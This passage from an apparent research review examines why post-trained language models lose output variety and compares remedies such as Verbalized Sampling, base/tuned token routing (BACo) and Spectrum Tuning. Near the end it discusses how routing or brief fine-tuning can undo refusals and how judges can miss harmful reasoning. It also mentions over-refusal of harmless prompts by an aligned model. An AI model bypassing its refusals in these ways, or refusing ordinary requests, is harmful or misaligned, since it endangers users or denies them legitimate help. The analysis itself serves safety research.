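H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers, which is higher when they are more spread out. The other term is higher when the model gives answers that were likely under the reference model. A larger β strengthens both, so a trainer can't use it to increase variety without also keeping the model closer to the reference model's behavior, including its flaws. Trainers who want the model to improve choose a small β, so the reward outweighs both terms. Slocum and colleagues object to controlling the two terms with a single weight. When they gave entropy a larger weight of its own, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model produced more varied answers with less loss of quality than it did at a higher temperature, which supports their account.

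*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the solution leaves some probability on every answer to which the reference model gave some, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. The proof is sound, but the remaining probability can be too small to matter in practice. In the bottom row of the table, B keeps a probability of about one in a million at β = 0.1, so a user would almost never see it.

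Narrowing can also happen when all the good answers earn the same reward. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out that the optimal solution then keeps the reference model's ratio between those answers. Suppose a base model solves a problem by method A in 45% of attempts and by method B in 5%, and fails in the other half. Both methods earn full reward. After ideal training with a weak penalty, the model almost never fails, and it uses A 90% of the time and B 10%. Changing the penalty's strength, β, doesn't alter this nine-to-one ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective itself leads to collapse, so a better training algorithm would only reach it more reliably.

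The formula predicts that variety among correct answers will stay the same, but d'Aliberti and colleagues found that it usually fell in actual training. This happens because the solution a model already favours is reinforced most often. With no penalty, every mixture of A and B gets the maximum reward, so nothing corrects a drift towards A.

### Raters who like familiar text

The formula turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability, but it doesn't explain where the differences in reward come from. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favour typical text. Psychologists have long known that people like things they have met before and find easily read statements more believable. The paper models the reward as

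r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

where r_true is the answer's real merit, the base model's probability stands in for how typical the text is, and α measures the raters' bias.

To estimate α, the team used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores and found that the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one large base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. For each standard deviation by which one answer was more typical than the other, the odds that raters found it more helpful rose by 42% to 47%.

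Putting this reward into the solution gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Among equally good answers, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to the base model's raised to a power greater than 1. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7. If a base model tells one joke 3% of the time and an equally funny one 1% of the time, the trained model tells the first about 1,600 times as often as the second.

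That calculation overstates the effect for longer answers. The estimate of α uses the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of n tokens, the power should be 1 + α/(nβ). At 100 tokens it is about 1.06, and the ratio between the jokes would rise from 3 to about 3.2. The bias could therefore matter a great deal for one-word answers and much less for stories, although HelpSteer's ratings weren't of one-word answers.

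Typicality is also hard to separate from quality. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organised, and base models may well give the clearer one a higher probability. Some of α would then reflect a reasonable preference for good writing. *Verbalized Sampling* also tests five base models on four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one of those datasets, so the preference for typical answers is not confined to human raters. This preference seems real, but these results are too weak to establish it as the main cause of mode collapse.

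### Where in post-training the variety goes

All of this theory concerns rewards, which SFT doesn't use. If rewards fully explained the narrowing, a model should keep its variety until preference optimisation begins.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) checked this with Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published a copy after every training stage. Three lines of models descend from the same base. The Think line learns to reason step by step, starting with SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models. The Instruct line learns to answer directly, from a wider set of sources. The RL-Zero line skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

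Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths, stories and contested questions of value. Their main score is the average distance between the embeddings of two answers to the same prompt. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's score.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
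| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct end up almost equally narrow, but the training stages contribute differently. Both lines lose most of their variety during SFT, which uses no reward, and the Think line's reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty. The KL formula therefore applies mainly to the DPO stage, which reduced variety by 23 points in the Instruct line and only 4 in the Think line. The Think line might have lost more during DPO if SFT had left more variety to lose.

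The RL-Zero models kept most of the base model's variety, with a median of 94% across tasks and no task below 71%, partly because they still wrote much like a base model. On school maths problems, they were right in 49% to 61% of single attempts, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. Their stories beat the base model's only about half the time, while the Think and Instruct models' stories won more than 97% of the time.

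The Think model's stories also became more alike in meaning, even as their wording became more varied. Its score for varied phrasing in story writing rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A user who judges variety by skimming for repeated phrases could miss the loss entirely.

Some of the variety in a base model's output comes from mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone, for tasks that a program can check. In a test of following explicit constraints, 83% of the drop in variety remained. In a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of the lost variety there came from wrong answers.

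Forcing the Think models to answer without reasoning first made them less accurate but no more varied. The narrowing is in the weights, so a user can't undo it by switching off the reasoning.

### How supervised fine-tuning can narrow or widen output

SFT trains a model to match its examples, so in principle the model should reproduce their spread, whether narrow or wide. The Olmo results fit this. The Think line's examples came from two models, and its variety fell sharply. The Instruct line's SFT started from the already narrowed Think model rather than the base, and training on more varied sources recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues caution that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own, so the more varied sources may not explain all of the recovery.

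More direct evidence comes from Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same:

C = Σ p_i²

If people split 60/30/10 over three options, C is 0.46. A model that splits 90/8/2 has a C of about 0.82. The ratio of the model's C to the human C is 1.8, and a ratio above 1 means the model's answers repeat more often than people's do.

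Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the models began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and all four came close to 1 with enough human examples. On programming problems, the starting ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model's solutions were more varied than those of human programmers. Fine-tuning moved the models closer to the human level of variety, whether they started above or below it.

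They also proved that the gap between the two collision probabilities cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If that divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. A model that fits its examples closely enough must therefore have roughly the right amount of variety. A model trained on too few examples can have too much variety or too little. Differences between training runs always add to repetition, but the model's remaining bias can add to it or offset it, depending on where the model started.

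A model can match the public's variety of answers and still misrepresent its opinion. A model that splits 10/30/60 also has a C of 0.46, and so a perfect ratio of 1, but it gets the public's opinion backwards. The four models had also already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't measure what SFT does to a base model. It does show that SFT need not narrow output, and that the source of the examples matters. A model trained on answers from a couple of other models is likely to sound like them.

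### Sameness that base models already have

Alternatively, tuning may only bring out a narrowness that was already there, as *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues. West also co-wrote the 2025 paper that found base models better at randomness and creativity, so the new paper qualifies his earlier one.

Fortier and colleagues gave three base models, none of which had been through post-training, the beginning of a sentence to complete. When the text was only "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the Llama 3.1 8B base model compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, which is how a chat assistant might begin, the same model compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. With the same phrase, Olmo 3 called time a thief in 85% of its answers and Qwen3 did so in 76%.

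Answers on other topics converged less. The most common image for hope made up 29% to 34% of answers, and the most common one for nostalgia 16% to 31%. Schaeffer and colleagues had already found that time is an unusually stale subject for metaphors, so the 87% for time is closer to an extreme than to a typical case.

The team also tested how much SFT could change such preferences. They trained the Llama base model on 950 general instructions plus 30 examples of metaphors about other subjects, enough to teach the format without suggesting any image for time or hope. Favourite images appeared anyway for four of the five topics. They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data and counted how often its image came back:

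| Image in the added metaphor | Share of later answers that used it |
|---|---|
| The model's existing favourite | 48% to 92% |
| Its sixth most common image | 1% to 12% |
| A food the model had never used | The model failed to learn it |

After training on a metaphor that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. Fortier and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning can reveal and amplify a preference but cannot introduce one.

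Their own follow-up weakens that conclusion. When the sandwich metaphor appeared five to seven times among roughly a thousand training examples, instead of once, the model did learn it. SFT can evidently teach a model new habits if the training data repeats them enough, and commercial post-training repeats some kinds of answer, such as refusals, many thousands of times.

It is also unclear how much of the base models' behavior comes from tuned models. Text from chat assistants is now common on the internet, and some developers add instructions and answers to their pretraining data. A base model prompted with "Sure! Happy to help." may therefore be imitating tuned models' text from its training data. Fortier and colleagues suggest that such data could explain why Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others to converge. They did not examine the pretraining data, so the narrow distribution could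 come from human clichés, machine-written text or both. Repeating the test on a base model trained only on text from before chat assistants existed would help separate the two.

In either case, a base model can produce both the varied and the narrow distribution, depending on the prompt. This helps explain why the Olmo models lose so much variety at SFT, which teaches a model to treat every prompt as a request to an assistant. A base model can also lose much of its advantage in variety when the prompt sounds like a chat or opens with a few stock examples.

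### Does safety tuning itself cause the loss?

None of these studies varies only the safety data. In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues wrote that no existing study had separated the effect of the training method from that of the training data, and the effect of one kind of data is an even narrower question. Mohammadi's *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024), an early paper on the subject, compared base and chat versions of Llama 2. The chat versions had been trained to follow instructions and please raters as well as to be less offensive, so the comparison doesn't show that debiasing caused the narrower output, although the paper's subtitle, "The Price of Debiasing Language Models", suggests that it did.

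There is better evidence for a related point, that models lose variety without any safety tuning. The phrase "Sure! Happy to help." narrowed the range of a base model's metaphors without any training. Variety also fell in d'Aliberti and colleagues' experiments, where the rewards had nothing to do with harm. Dierking and colleagues made models one-sided by training them on questions about everyday decisions. Slocum and colleagues found that DPO on a general collection of chat and reasoning preferences made a model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions markedly more overconfident. Jang and colleagues link the failure to sample at random to training for instruction-following rather than to social biases acquired in alignment.

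Safety tuning is therefore not necessary for the loss of variety, but it could still add to it. The KL solution gives some reason to expect a limited effect on ordinary requests, because it applies to each prompt separately. A reward for refusing to explain how to build a bomb changes the ideal answers to that prompt, but not the ideal answers to "Write a poem about coffee". Safety tuning is supposed to make answers to harmful prompts uniform, and it does, to the point that most refusals open with stock phrases. If it also made poems about coffee less varied, that effect would have to spill over from training on harmful prompts, which can happen because a network uses the same weights for every prompt.

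Some spillover occurs, but the amount varies by model. On XSTest, the aligned version of Gemma 3 27B refused far more harmless but alarming-sounding prompts than the unaligned version did, while the two versions of Llama 3.3 70B hardly differed. Refusal rates don't show whether spillover extends to prompts that don't sound dangerous, such as those about coffee.

Safety training could also narrow output through the reward model. If raters mark cautious, balanced answers as safer, the reward model may learn to score caution highly everywhere, including in film reviews and ghost stories. Preference optimisation would then amplify that small bonus as it does any other. This is speculation, but a developer could test it by training reward models with and without safety data and comparing how they score bold and cautious answers to harmless prompts.

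Safety tuning seems most likely to have an effect of its own on particular kinds of content. Hu and colleagues suspected this when tuned models failed on questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs. A model could write a hundred quite different crime stories without a single convincing blackmailer. The usual diversity scores would not detect this, because they measure how much the answers differ, not which answers never appear.

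An experiment to settle the question would be fairly cheap by the standards of the field. Lambert and colleagues have already trained versions of Tülu 3 with and without the safety prompts at the SFT stage. A researcher could ask both for random numbers, short poems and answers to open-ended requests, and report results separately for harmless prompts, prompts that only sound dangerous and harmful prompts. Leaving out the safety examples also changes the size and mix of the training data, so a careful researcher would replace them with the same number of ordinary ones. They would also train each version several times to measure how much runs of the same recipe differ, and repeat the comparison at the preference stage.

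Given the evidence so far, safety tuning is unlikely to be the main cause of narrow output. Training examples from too few sources, preference optimisation and the assistant format each narrow output even without safety data. Helpful-only models and tuned models whose refusals have been removed have been through all three, so they are unlikely to come close to the base model's variety on harmless requests. Either might write a fictional blackmailer better than a safety-tuned model would, but neither is a promising choice for someone who wants twenty different poems about coffee.

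## Ways to get varied output while keeping safety tuning

Someone who wants twenty different poems about coffee may not need a base model. A tuned model keeps some of its base model's variety, and a better prompt can bring out more of it. If that isn't enough, a program can combine a base model with a tuned one, or a developer can train a model to keep its variety. Each option takes more work than the one before, and some could weaken the safety tuning.

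### Asking for answers with probabilities

The cheapest option is a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in the paper that blamed mode collapse on raters' taste for typical text. It has four steps:

1. Ask the tuned model for several answers, usually five, each with a number for its probability.
2. Have a program separate the answers from the numbers.
3. Divide each number by the total, so that they add up to 1.
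4. Draw one answer with a random-number generator.

A writer who wants to read all five answers can stop after the first step.

In one of the paper's examples, a model asked five times for a joke about cars gave the same pun about a fork in the road every time. With Verbalized Sampling, it gave five different jokes, about a car applying for a job, a Jedi's car, a sheep's car, a car breaking up with a bicycle and a car visiting an art museum. Suppose it had assigned them probabilities of 0.30, 0.15, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10. These add up to 0.80, so step 3 rescales them to 0.375, 0.1875, 0.1875, 0.125 and 0.125. The first two jokes cover random numbers up to 0.5625 and the third covers those up to 0.75, so a draw of 0.62 gives the sheep joke. Two users who each get a joke drawn from this list will get the same one about 24% of the time.

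According to Zhang and colleagues, this works because the typical reply to a request for a joke is the most familiar joke, while the typical reply to a request for a distribution is a range of jokes. The method relies on tuned models' ability to describe probabilities that they cannot sample from. When Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for the 50 US states, the averages over ten trials were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of pretraining text (a KL divergence of 0.12, where 0 is a perfect match). When asked directly for a state, the model kept naming California and Texas.

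For stories, the numbers are best read as a rough ranking of how typical each answer is. They can't be real probabilities, because the chance of a model writing any particular story word for word is practically zero. To get less typical answers, users can ask only for those with a probability below a limit such as 0.10. In tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower limits gave more varied poems, stories and jokes.

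### How much the probabilities add

Zhang and colleagues report that Verbalized Sampling produced creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. They collected 30 answers to each prompt and scored diversity as 100 × (1 − s), where s is the average similarity between the answers' embeddings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the quality. The table gives diversity scores for continuations of poems, with quality scores in brackets.

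| Model | One poem per request | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities | Five with probabilities, then five more in the same chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 (68.6) | 10.6 (65.6) | 15.2 (63.7) | 16.2 (69.6) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 10.2 (61.4) | 21.4 (60.6) | 22.4 (61.1) | 30.4 (69.9) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 (65.6) | 22.2 (66.4) | 28.2 (65.0) | 27.8 (74.6) |
| o3 | 13.2 (77.0) | 26.8 (76.9) | 26.0 (77.0) | 22.2 (79.5) |
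| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.4 (48.7) | 24.2 (41.5) | 28.0 (41.5) | 31.6 (45.5) |

Much of the gain in variety comes from asking for a list. For Claude 4 Sonnet and o3, a plain list was about twice as varied as separate poems, and the probabilities added almost nothing. GPT-4.1 gained nothing from a plain list, but the probabilities made its poems 43% more varied. Lists lowered the quality of GPT-4.1's and Llama's poems. Continuing in the same chat recovered all of that loss for GPT-4.1 and over half for Llama.

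Human raters also found the outputs more varied. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of jokes 1.83 on average with direct requests, 2.93 when the prompt asked for a list, and 3.01 when it also asked for probabilities. For stories, asking for a list hardly helped (2.74 to 2.76), but also asking for probabilities raised the rating to 3.06.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers a model could give, measuring how much of the range of possible answers each prompt covered on a set of simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% with the plain request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. An 8B Llama model covered 92.4% and 89.3%, respectively. The position of the instruction explains much of the difference for GPT-4o. The original prompt puts it in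 the system message, and a plain request placed there covered only 76.3%. A user might therefore start by requesting a plain list in the user message, then ask for probabilities as well if the answers are still too alike.

Zhang and colleagues compared the method with a base model using the 70B Tülu family from West and Potts's poetry contests. The Llama base model's poems scored 45.4 for diversity, which is not a measure of originality. When asked directly for poems, the tuned model scored 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, its score stayed near 30 at every tuning stage, about two thirds of the base model's. Some of the base model's variety probably came from poems that went wrong, so the gap in useful variety may be smaller.

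Verbalized Sampling can also make simulated people behave more like real ones. In a set of real conversations, one person tries to persuade another to give part of a small payment, up to $2, to a children's charity. Models prompted directly to play the second person were rather agreeable donors. With Verbalized Sampling, some hesitated or changed their minds, and the spread of donations moved closer to that of real people. GPT-4.1 using the method did about as well as a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on the real conversations, though the simulated people still used more complex language than real people.

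Generating five answers and using one produces roughly five times as much text as generating a single answer, so the method suits a writer better than a busy chat service. Small models also benefit less. In the creative-writing tests, the larger GPT and Gemini models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as the smaller ones.

Because the method changes only the prompt, the safety tuning stays in place. Zhang and colleagues report no loss of safety in their evaluation. An operator who asks for unlikely answers should still repeat such a test, because the likely answer to a harmful request is a refusal, and the prompt could steer the model away from it. Any filter also has to check all five answers, including any the program stores but doesn't show the user.

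### Switching between a base and a tuned model

Base-Aligned Model Collaboration (BACo) has a base model and a tuned model write one answer together. In a pilot for *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took open-ended requests from a collection of real chats and sampled ten answers to each from the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. The base model gave an average of 8.13 different answers per request, and the tuned model gave 2.58. A reward model gave the tuned answers an average quality score of 7.62 and the base answers 1.28.

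The second ratio is less meaningful than the first, because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary. Adding 10 to both scores would reduce the ratio to 1.6 without changing the gap between the models. The first ratio has the usual problem that failed answers count as different ones, and a score of 1.28 suggests that many of the base model's answers failed.

In BACo, a simple program called a router decides which model writes the next token. The best version applies two rules in order:

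1. If the tuned model's most likely next token is punctuation or formatting, the tuned model writes it.
2. Otherwise, the base model writes the token if its own highest probability is below a threshold γ. If not, the tuned model does.

It may seem odd to use the base model when it is least certain. But a low top probability means that many continuations are plausible, so this is where a random draw adds the most variety. When the base model is nearly certain of the next token, there is little variety to gain. Suppose γ is 0.3 and someone asks where to go in the summer:

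| Text so far | Tuned model's likeliest token | Base model's highest probability | Model that writes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| "For your summer trip, visit" | "Yellowstone" | 0.08 | Base, which draws "Maine" |
| "For your summer trip, visit Maine" | A comma | 0.25 | Tuned, by the first rule |
| "For your summer trip, visit Maine, where you" | "can" | 0.60 | Tuned, by the second rule |

The base model supplies the unusual destination and the tuned model builds a sentence around it. With a higher γ, the base model writes more of the text, so users can adjust the balance between variety and quality. The program switches models only between words, because the two models might split a word into different tokens. Other versions of the router use entropy to measure uncertainty, or leave function words such as "and" and "if" to the tuned model.

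### How well BACo works

Wang and colleagues tested BACo on short requests, dialogue and creative writing, using 11 measures of diversity and two of quality. They varied each method's settings and plotted diversity against quality. Coverage is the area under the resulting curve, so it is high for a method that offers good combinations of the two across a wide range. Dominance is a method's share of the best combinations found by any method. The table gives averages over all tasks, with separate dominance figures for diversity of wording and of meaning.

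| Method | Coverage | Dominance, wording | Dominance, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model at various temperatures | 0.098 | 12.7% | 16.0% |
| Tuned model at various temperatures | 0.186 | 49.0% | 29.2% |
| Nudging | 0.261 | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| BACo | 0.403 | 24.9% | 40.5% |

Nudging is an earlier method in which a tuned model inserts some tokens while a base model writes. BACo has the highest coverage and does best on meaning. The tuned model does best on wording, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to long, poor texts produced at high temperatures. They also tested two prompting methods, rewording the request and asking for more answers in the same chat. They did not test Verbalized Sampling, so these results don't show that BACo is better than a good prompt.

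On NoveltyBench, the routing rule made little difference to coverage, which was 0.474 for the best router and 0.451 for one that chose between the models at random. The rules helped more when diversity was measured by meaning, where the best router's dominance was 31% and the random router's was 17%. A base model seemed essential, because coverage fell to 0.014 when Wang and colleagues used the same rules to combine two tuned Llama models.

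Four expert annotators also compared BACo with the tuned model. They found BACo's answers more varied for 79% of NoveltyBench prompts and 64% of the real chat requests, and more creative for 80% and 62%. They rated BACo's quality higher too, although the reward model had scored the two almost equally. The annotators did not judge the base model's answers, so it is unclear whether BACo is as original as the base model.

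BACo's outputs are still quite similar to one another. With 70B Llama models on the open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, 15% of BACo's output fell into the range that Wang and colleagues call genuinely diverse (similarity below 0.6). The tuned model reached 8% with min-p sampling, which drops tokens that are much less likely than the top one, and 5% with top-p.

BACo needs the weights of both models, or at least access to both while they generate text, which rules out commercial models whose base versions are not available. Running two models also takes more computation per token. At settings that favour variety, one model sometimes ends the answer too soon. A program can detect unusually short answers and regenerate them, which takes a little more computation.

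The effect on safety is a bigger concern. Wang and colleagues found that the base model contributes most at the start of an answer, where many openings are plausible. If the base model writes the opening of an answer to a harmful request, it may leave out the stock phrase that begins most refusals, and the tuned model might then continue an answer it would have refused to start. This could happen even though the tuned model's weights are unchanged.

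In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues measure diversity and quality rather than safety. They acknowledge that more variety could amplify harmful output and recommend standard content filtering. A developer could also have the tuned model answer every request alone first, and use the base model only if the tuned model doesn't refuse. This would take more computation, and it wouldn't catch harmful content that the base model adds when responding to a harmless request.

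### Base-model drafts with a tuned editor

A simpler way to combine two models is to have the base model write a whole draft and the tuned model improve it. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to produce synthetic training data, which consists of examples that one model writes to train another. Variety is valuable here because a model learns little from a thousand versions of the same problem.

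The base model receives a few sample problems and writes new ones. The tuned model then refines each draft, and the trainers fine-tune a third model on the results. Zhu and colleagues tested the data by measuring the third model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Source of the training problems | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B base, unedited | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B base, edited by its tuned version | 29.8% |
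| GPT-4o alone | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B base, edited by GPT-4o | 35.8% |

GPT-4o's own problems were no more useful than the base model's unedited drafts, but GPT-4o edited those drafts very well. Each model supplies something the other lacks, so using both works better on this task than using a base model alone.

A better prompt can produce similar benefits without a base model. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition maths problems each, then trained three small models on them. Before training, the small models' average accuracy on three maths tests was 32.8%. Training on problems requested one at a time lowered it to 30.6%. Training on problems from plain lists raised it to 34.3%, and on those from the best form of Verbalized Sampling, to 37.5%. The two studies used different models and tests, so they don't show which method is better, but Verbalized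 Sampling is easier to try first.

The main danger with school maths is a wrong answer, but a base model's draft of a story, dialogue or simulated complaint may contain slurs, private details or dangerous instructions. A tuned model editing such a draft might refuse, remove the harmful part, or correct the grammar and leave the harm in. It might leave the harm in because most refusal training covers requests for harmful content, which differ from an instruction to improve a text. Harm can also be hard to see in a single draft. If every thief in a thousand stories comes from the same country, an editor that sees one story at a time can't detect the pattern.

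Even a good editor leaves some harmful texts in a large dataset. If 1% of 100,000 drafts are harmful and the editor fixes 90% of those, 100 harmful texts remain, and the third model learns from them. Higher accuracy on GSM8K is no evidence that such texts are rare. The developer needs to check the finished data separately, preferably with a filter that only detects harm.

### Rewarding variety during training

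Developers can also change the training objective so that the model keeps more of its variety. Slocum and colleagues did this by separating the two parts of the KL penalty. If entropy gets its own weight λ, while β still controls how closely the model follows the reference model, the ideal solution becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/λ) × exp(r(y)/λ)

Suppose two poems start out equally likely and 60% of raters prefer the first. With λ at 0.5, the odds are 1.5² to 1, so the trained model would write the first poem 69% of the time, compared with 98% with λ at 0.1. The first poem would still be 19², or 361, times as likely as a bad poem that loses 95% of its comparisons with it. A moderate λ can therefore preserve differences in taste without bringing back most mistakes. But bad poems far outnumber good ones, so if λ is too high, their small probabilities add up to a large share of the output.

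Other researchers add a bonus for variety to preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) review these methods in *Spectrum Tuning* and say the methods have "somewhat improved" the balance between varied and valid answers. Wang and colleagues accept that the methods work but warn that changing a model's output distribution can damage its safety and helpfulness.

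Newer methods train the model to vary its answers on demand. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to tie different kinds of answer to "mode tokens" in the input. In principle, a program could pick a mode token at random, so the model would not have to produce the randomness itself. *PRISM* (2026) also gives the user a control over sampling, and uses it to give reinforcement learning a wider range of attempts. It reports that models trained this way on maths and code kept their variety during training, while models that started from standard SFT did not. The wider range of attempts serves the same purpose as the stored solutions in d'Aliberti and colleagues' experiments, which kept a model practising methods it would otherwise have dropped.

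### Spectrum Tuning

Sorensen and colleagues wanted a model that gives valid answers, as a tuned model does, while keeping a base model's range of outputs. They built a training set from more than 40 sources, including survey answers, poems, people's ratings and random draws. Each training text describes a task and then lists many outputs in random order. For example, a description might say that a die is loaded, and the outputs might be 6, 2, 6, 6 and 3.

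The model learns to predict each output from what comes before it. For the first output, it has only the task description, so the best prediction spreads the probability over all the plausible outputs. For later ones, it can also use the earlier outputs, so it learns to adjust its estimate as it sees more of them. The trainers compute the loss only on the outputs. In a fifth of cases, they leave out the description, so the model has to work out the task from the examples.

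They trained the base models of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B in this way. To test variety, they sampled 100 answers to each of 22 tasks with many valid answers that a program can check. The table gives the average number of distinct valid answers.

| Prompt | Base | Tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
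| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

Without examples in the prompt, fewer than 20% of the base models' answers were valid, so they did worse than the tuned models. With three examples, they produced about twice as many useful answers as the tuned models. The Spectrum-tuned models did best in every row, but their lead over the base models is large only when the prompt has no examples. A user who can write three good examples therefore gains much less from the extra training.

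Spectrum Tuning also matched distributions well. Across 21 comparisons on surveys, ratings and random draws that the training had not covered, it beat the base model in ten, tied with it in ten and did worse in one. The ordinary tuned models did much worse, but this comparison may underestimate them. Sorensen and colleagues read every model's prediction from its token probabilities, and Hu and colleagues found that tuned models predict surveys better when they state percentages.

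The method also helps predict one person's answers from their earlier ones. On five sets of multiple-choice tasks that were new to all three models, the Spectrum-tuned versions gave better probabilities than the base versions in 14 of 15 comparisons. But accuracy improved in only three comparisons, fell in two and stayed about the same in ten.

The results for ordinary chat requests are weaker. Human annotators checked whether answers from the three versions of Gemma were valid. On a selection of NoveltyBench prompts, the Spectrum-tuned version produced more distinct valid answers than the base or ordinary tuned version. On a second set of requests, it did no better than the base model, partly because it often ignored instructions such as "In five words". On standard tests of ability, the Spectrum-tuned models performed about as well as their base models and worse than the ordinary tuned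 ones, so they are a good replacement for a base model but a poor one for a general assistant.

They also don't keep the safety tuning, because they start from base models that never had any. By the usual definitions, they are lightly tuned models. Sorensen and colleagues leave open whether companies can offer models that match distributions well while "maintaining safety constraints".

In one side experiment, they began with the ordinary tuned models instead, and the results were nearly as good. The models gave 33.4, 42.0 and 45.2 different valid answers on the three kinds of prompt and matched distributions equally well. A tuned model can evidently regain most of its lost variety through further training. But Qi and colleagues found that brief further training can also undo refusals, so starting with a safe model does not guarantee that it stays safe.

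### Training on the answers a task needs

If a developer has real answers to a similar task, supervised fine-tuning may be enough. Skobelev and colleagues brought four small instruction-tuned models close to the human level of repetition by training them on survey answers. This takes fewer resources than changing all of post-training, but it needs data, and the benefit may not extend to other tasks. For example, a model trained on survey answers about trust in government may not write more varied poems.

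After such training, the developer should check whether the model matches human answers that were not in the training data, because its answers can vary as much as people's do and still express the wrong opinions. The developer should also check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. The survey data contain no refusals, so the training does nothing to preserve them, and a model that has stopped refusing could still match the survey well.

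Lambert and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training data for Tülu 3. Doing the same when training a model for variety might preserve its refusals without making its harmless answers more alike. A developer could test this by training a tuned model on Sorensen and colleagues' data with and without safety examples, then comparing the two versions on harmful requests and on the 22 variety tasks.

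## Harmful output from models without safety tuning

Giving up safety tuning for the sake of variety makes sense only if the harm it prevents is small or something else prevents it. Researchers usually estimate that harm with a harmfulness rate. They send a model a fixed set of harmful requests, and a second language model, called the judge, classifies each answer as harmful or not. Then

harmfulness rate = 100% × harmful answers / harmful requests

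Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the answers to their 330 requests, which cover 11 kinds of misuse. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, and the tuned version to none. For Gemma 7B, the rates were 85.4% for the base version and 2.1% for the tuned version.

Those models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the comparison measures the effect of all post-training, not just safety tuning. Lambert and colleagues trained a version of Tülu 3 without safety data, which is better evidence about safety tuning. It scored much lower on safety than the version trained with that data, which shows that the safety data prevented many failures that the rest of post-training did not.

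### What the rate leaves out

A model that gives no harmful answers in a test can still give them in use. If its true rate of harmful answers were 0.9%, a test with 330 requests would find none about one time in twenty. At that rate, a service that received 100,000 harmful requests would give harmful answers to about 900 of them.

Judges make mistakes too, and a judge may give different verdicts on the same answer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the majority verdict from nine runs of its judge on each answer. If a judge is wrong 20% of the time and its errors are independent, this reduces the error rate to about 2%. Majority voting doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake on an answer every time.

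Researchers also disagree about whether to judge a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. Li and colleagues, who tested 32 open-weight models, called a reasoning model's response safe only if both were safe. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) has a judge grade only the final answers to 313 requests, from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe). A model that works out a dangerous procedure in its reasoning and then refuses would be rated unsafe by the first method and safe by the second.

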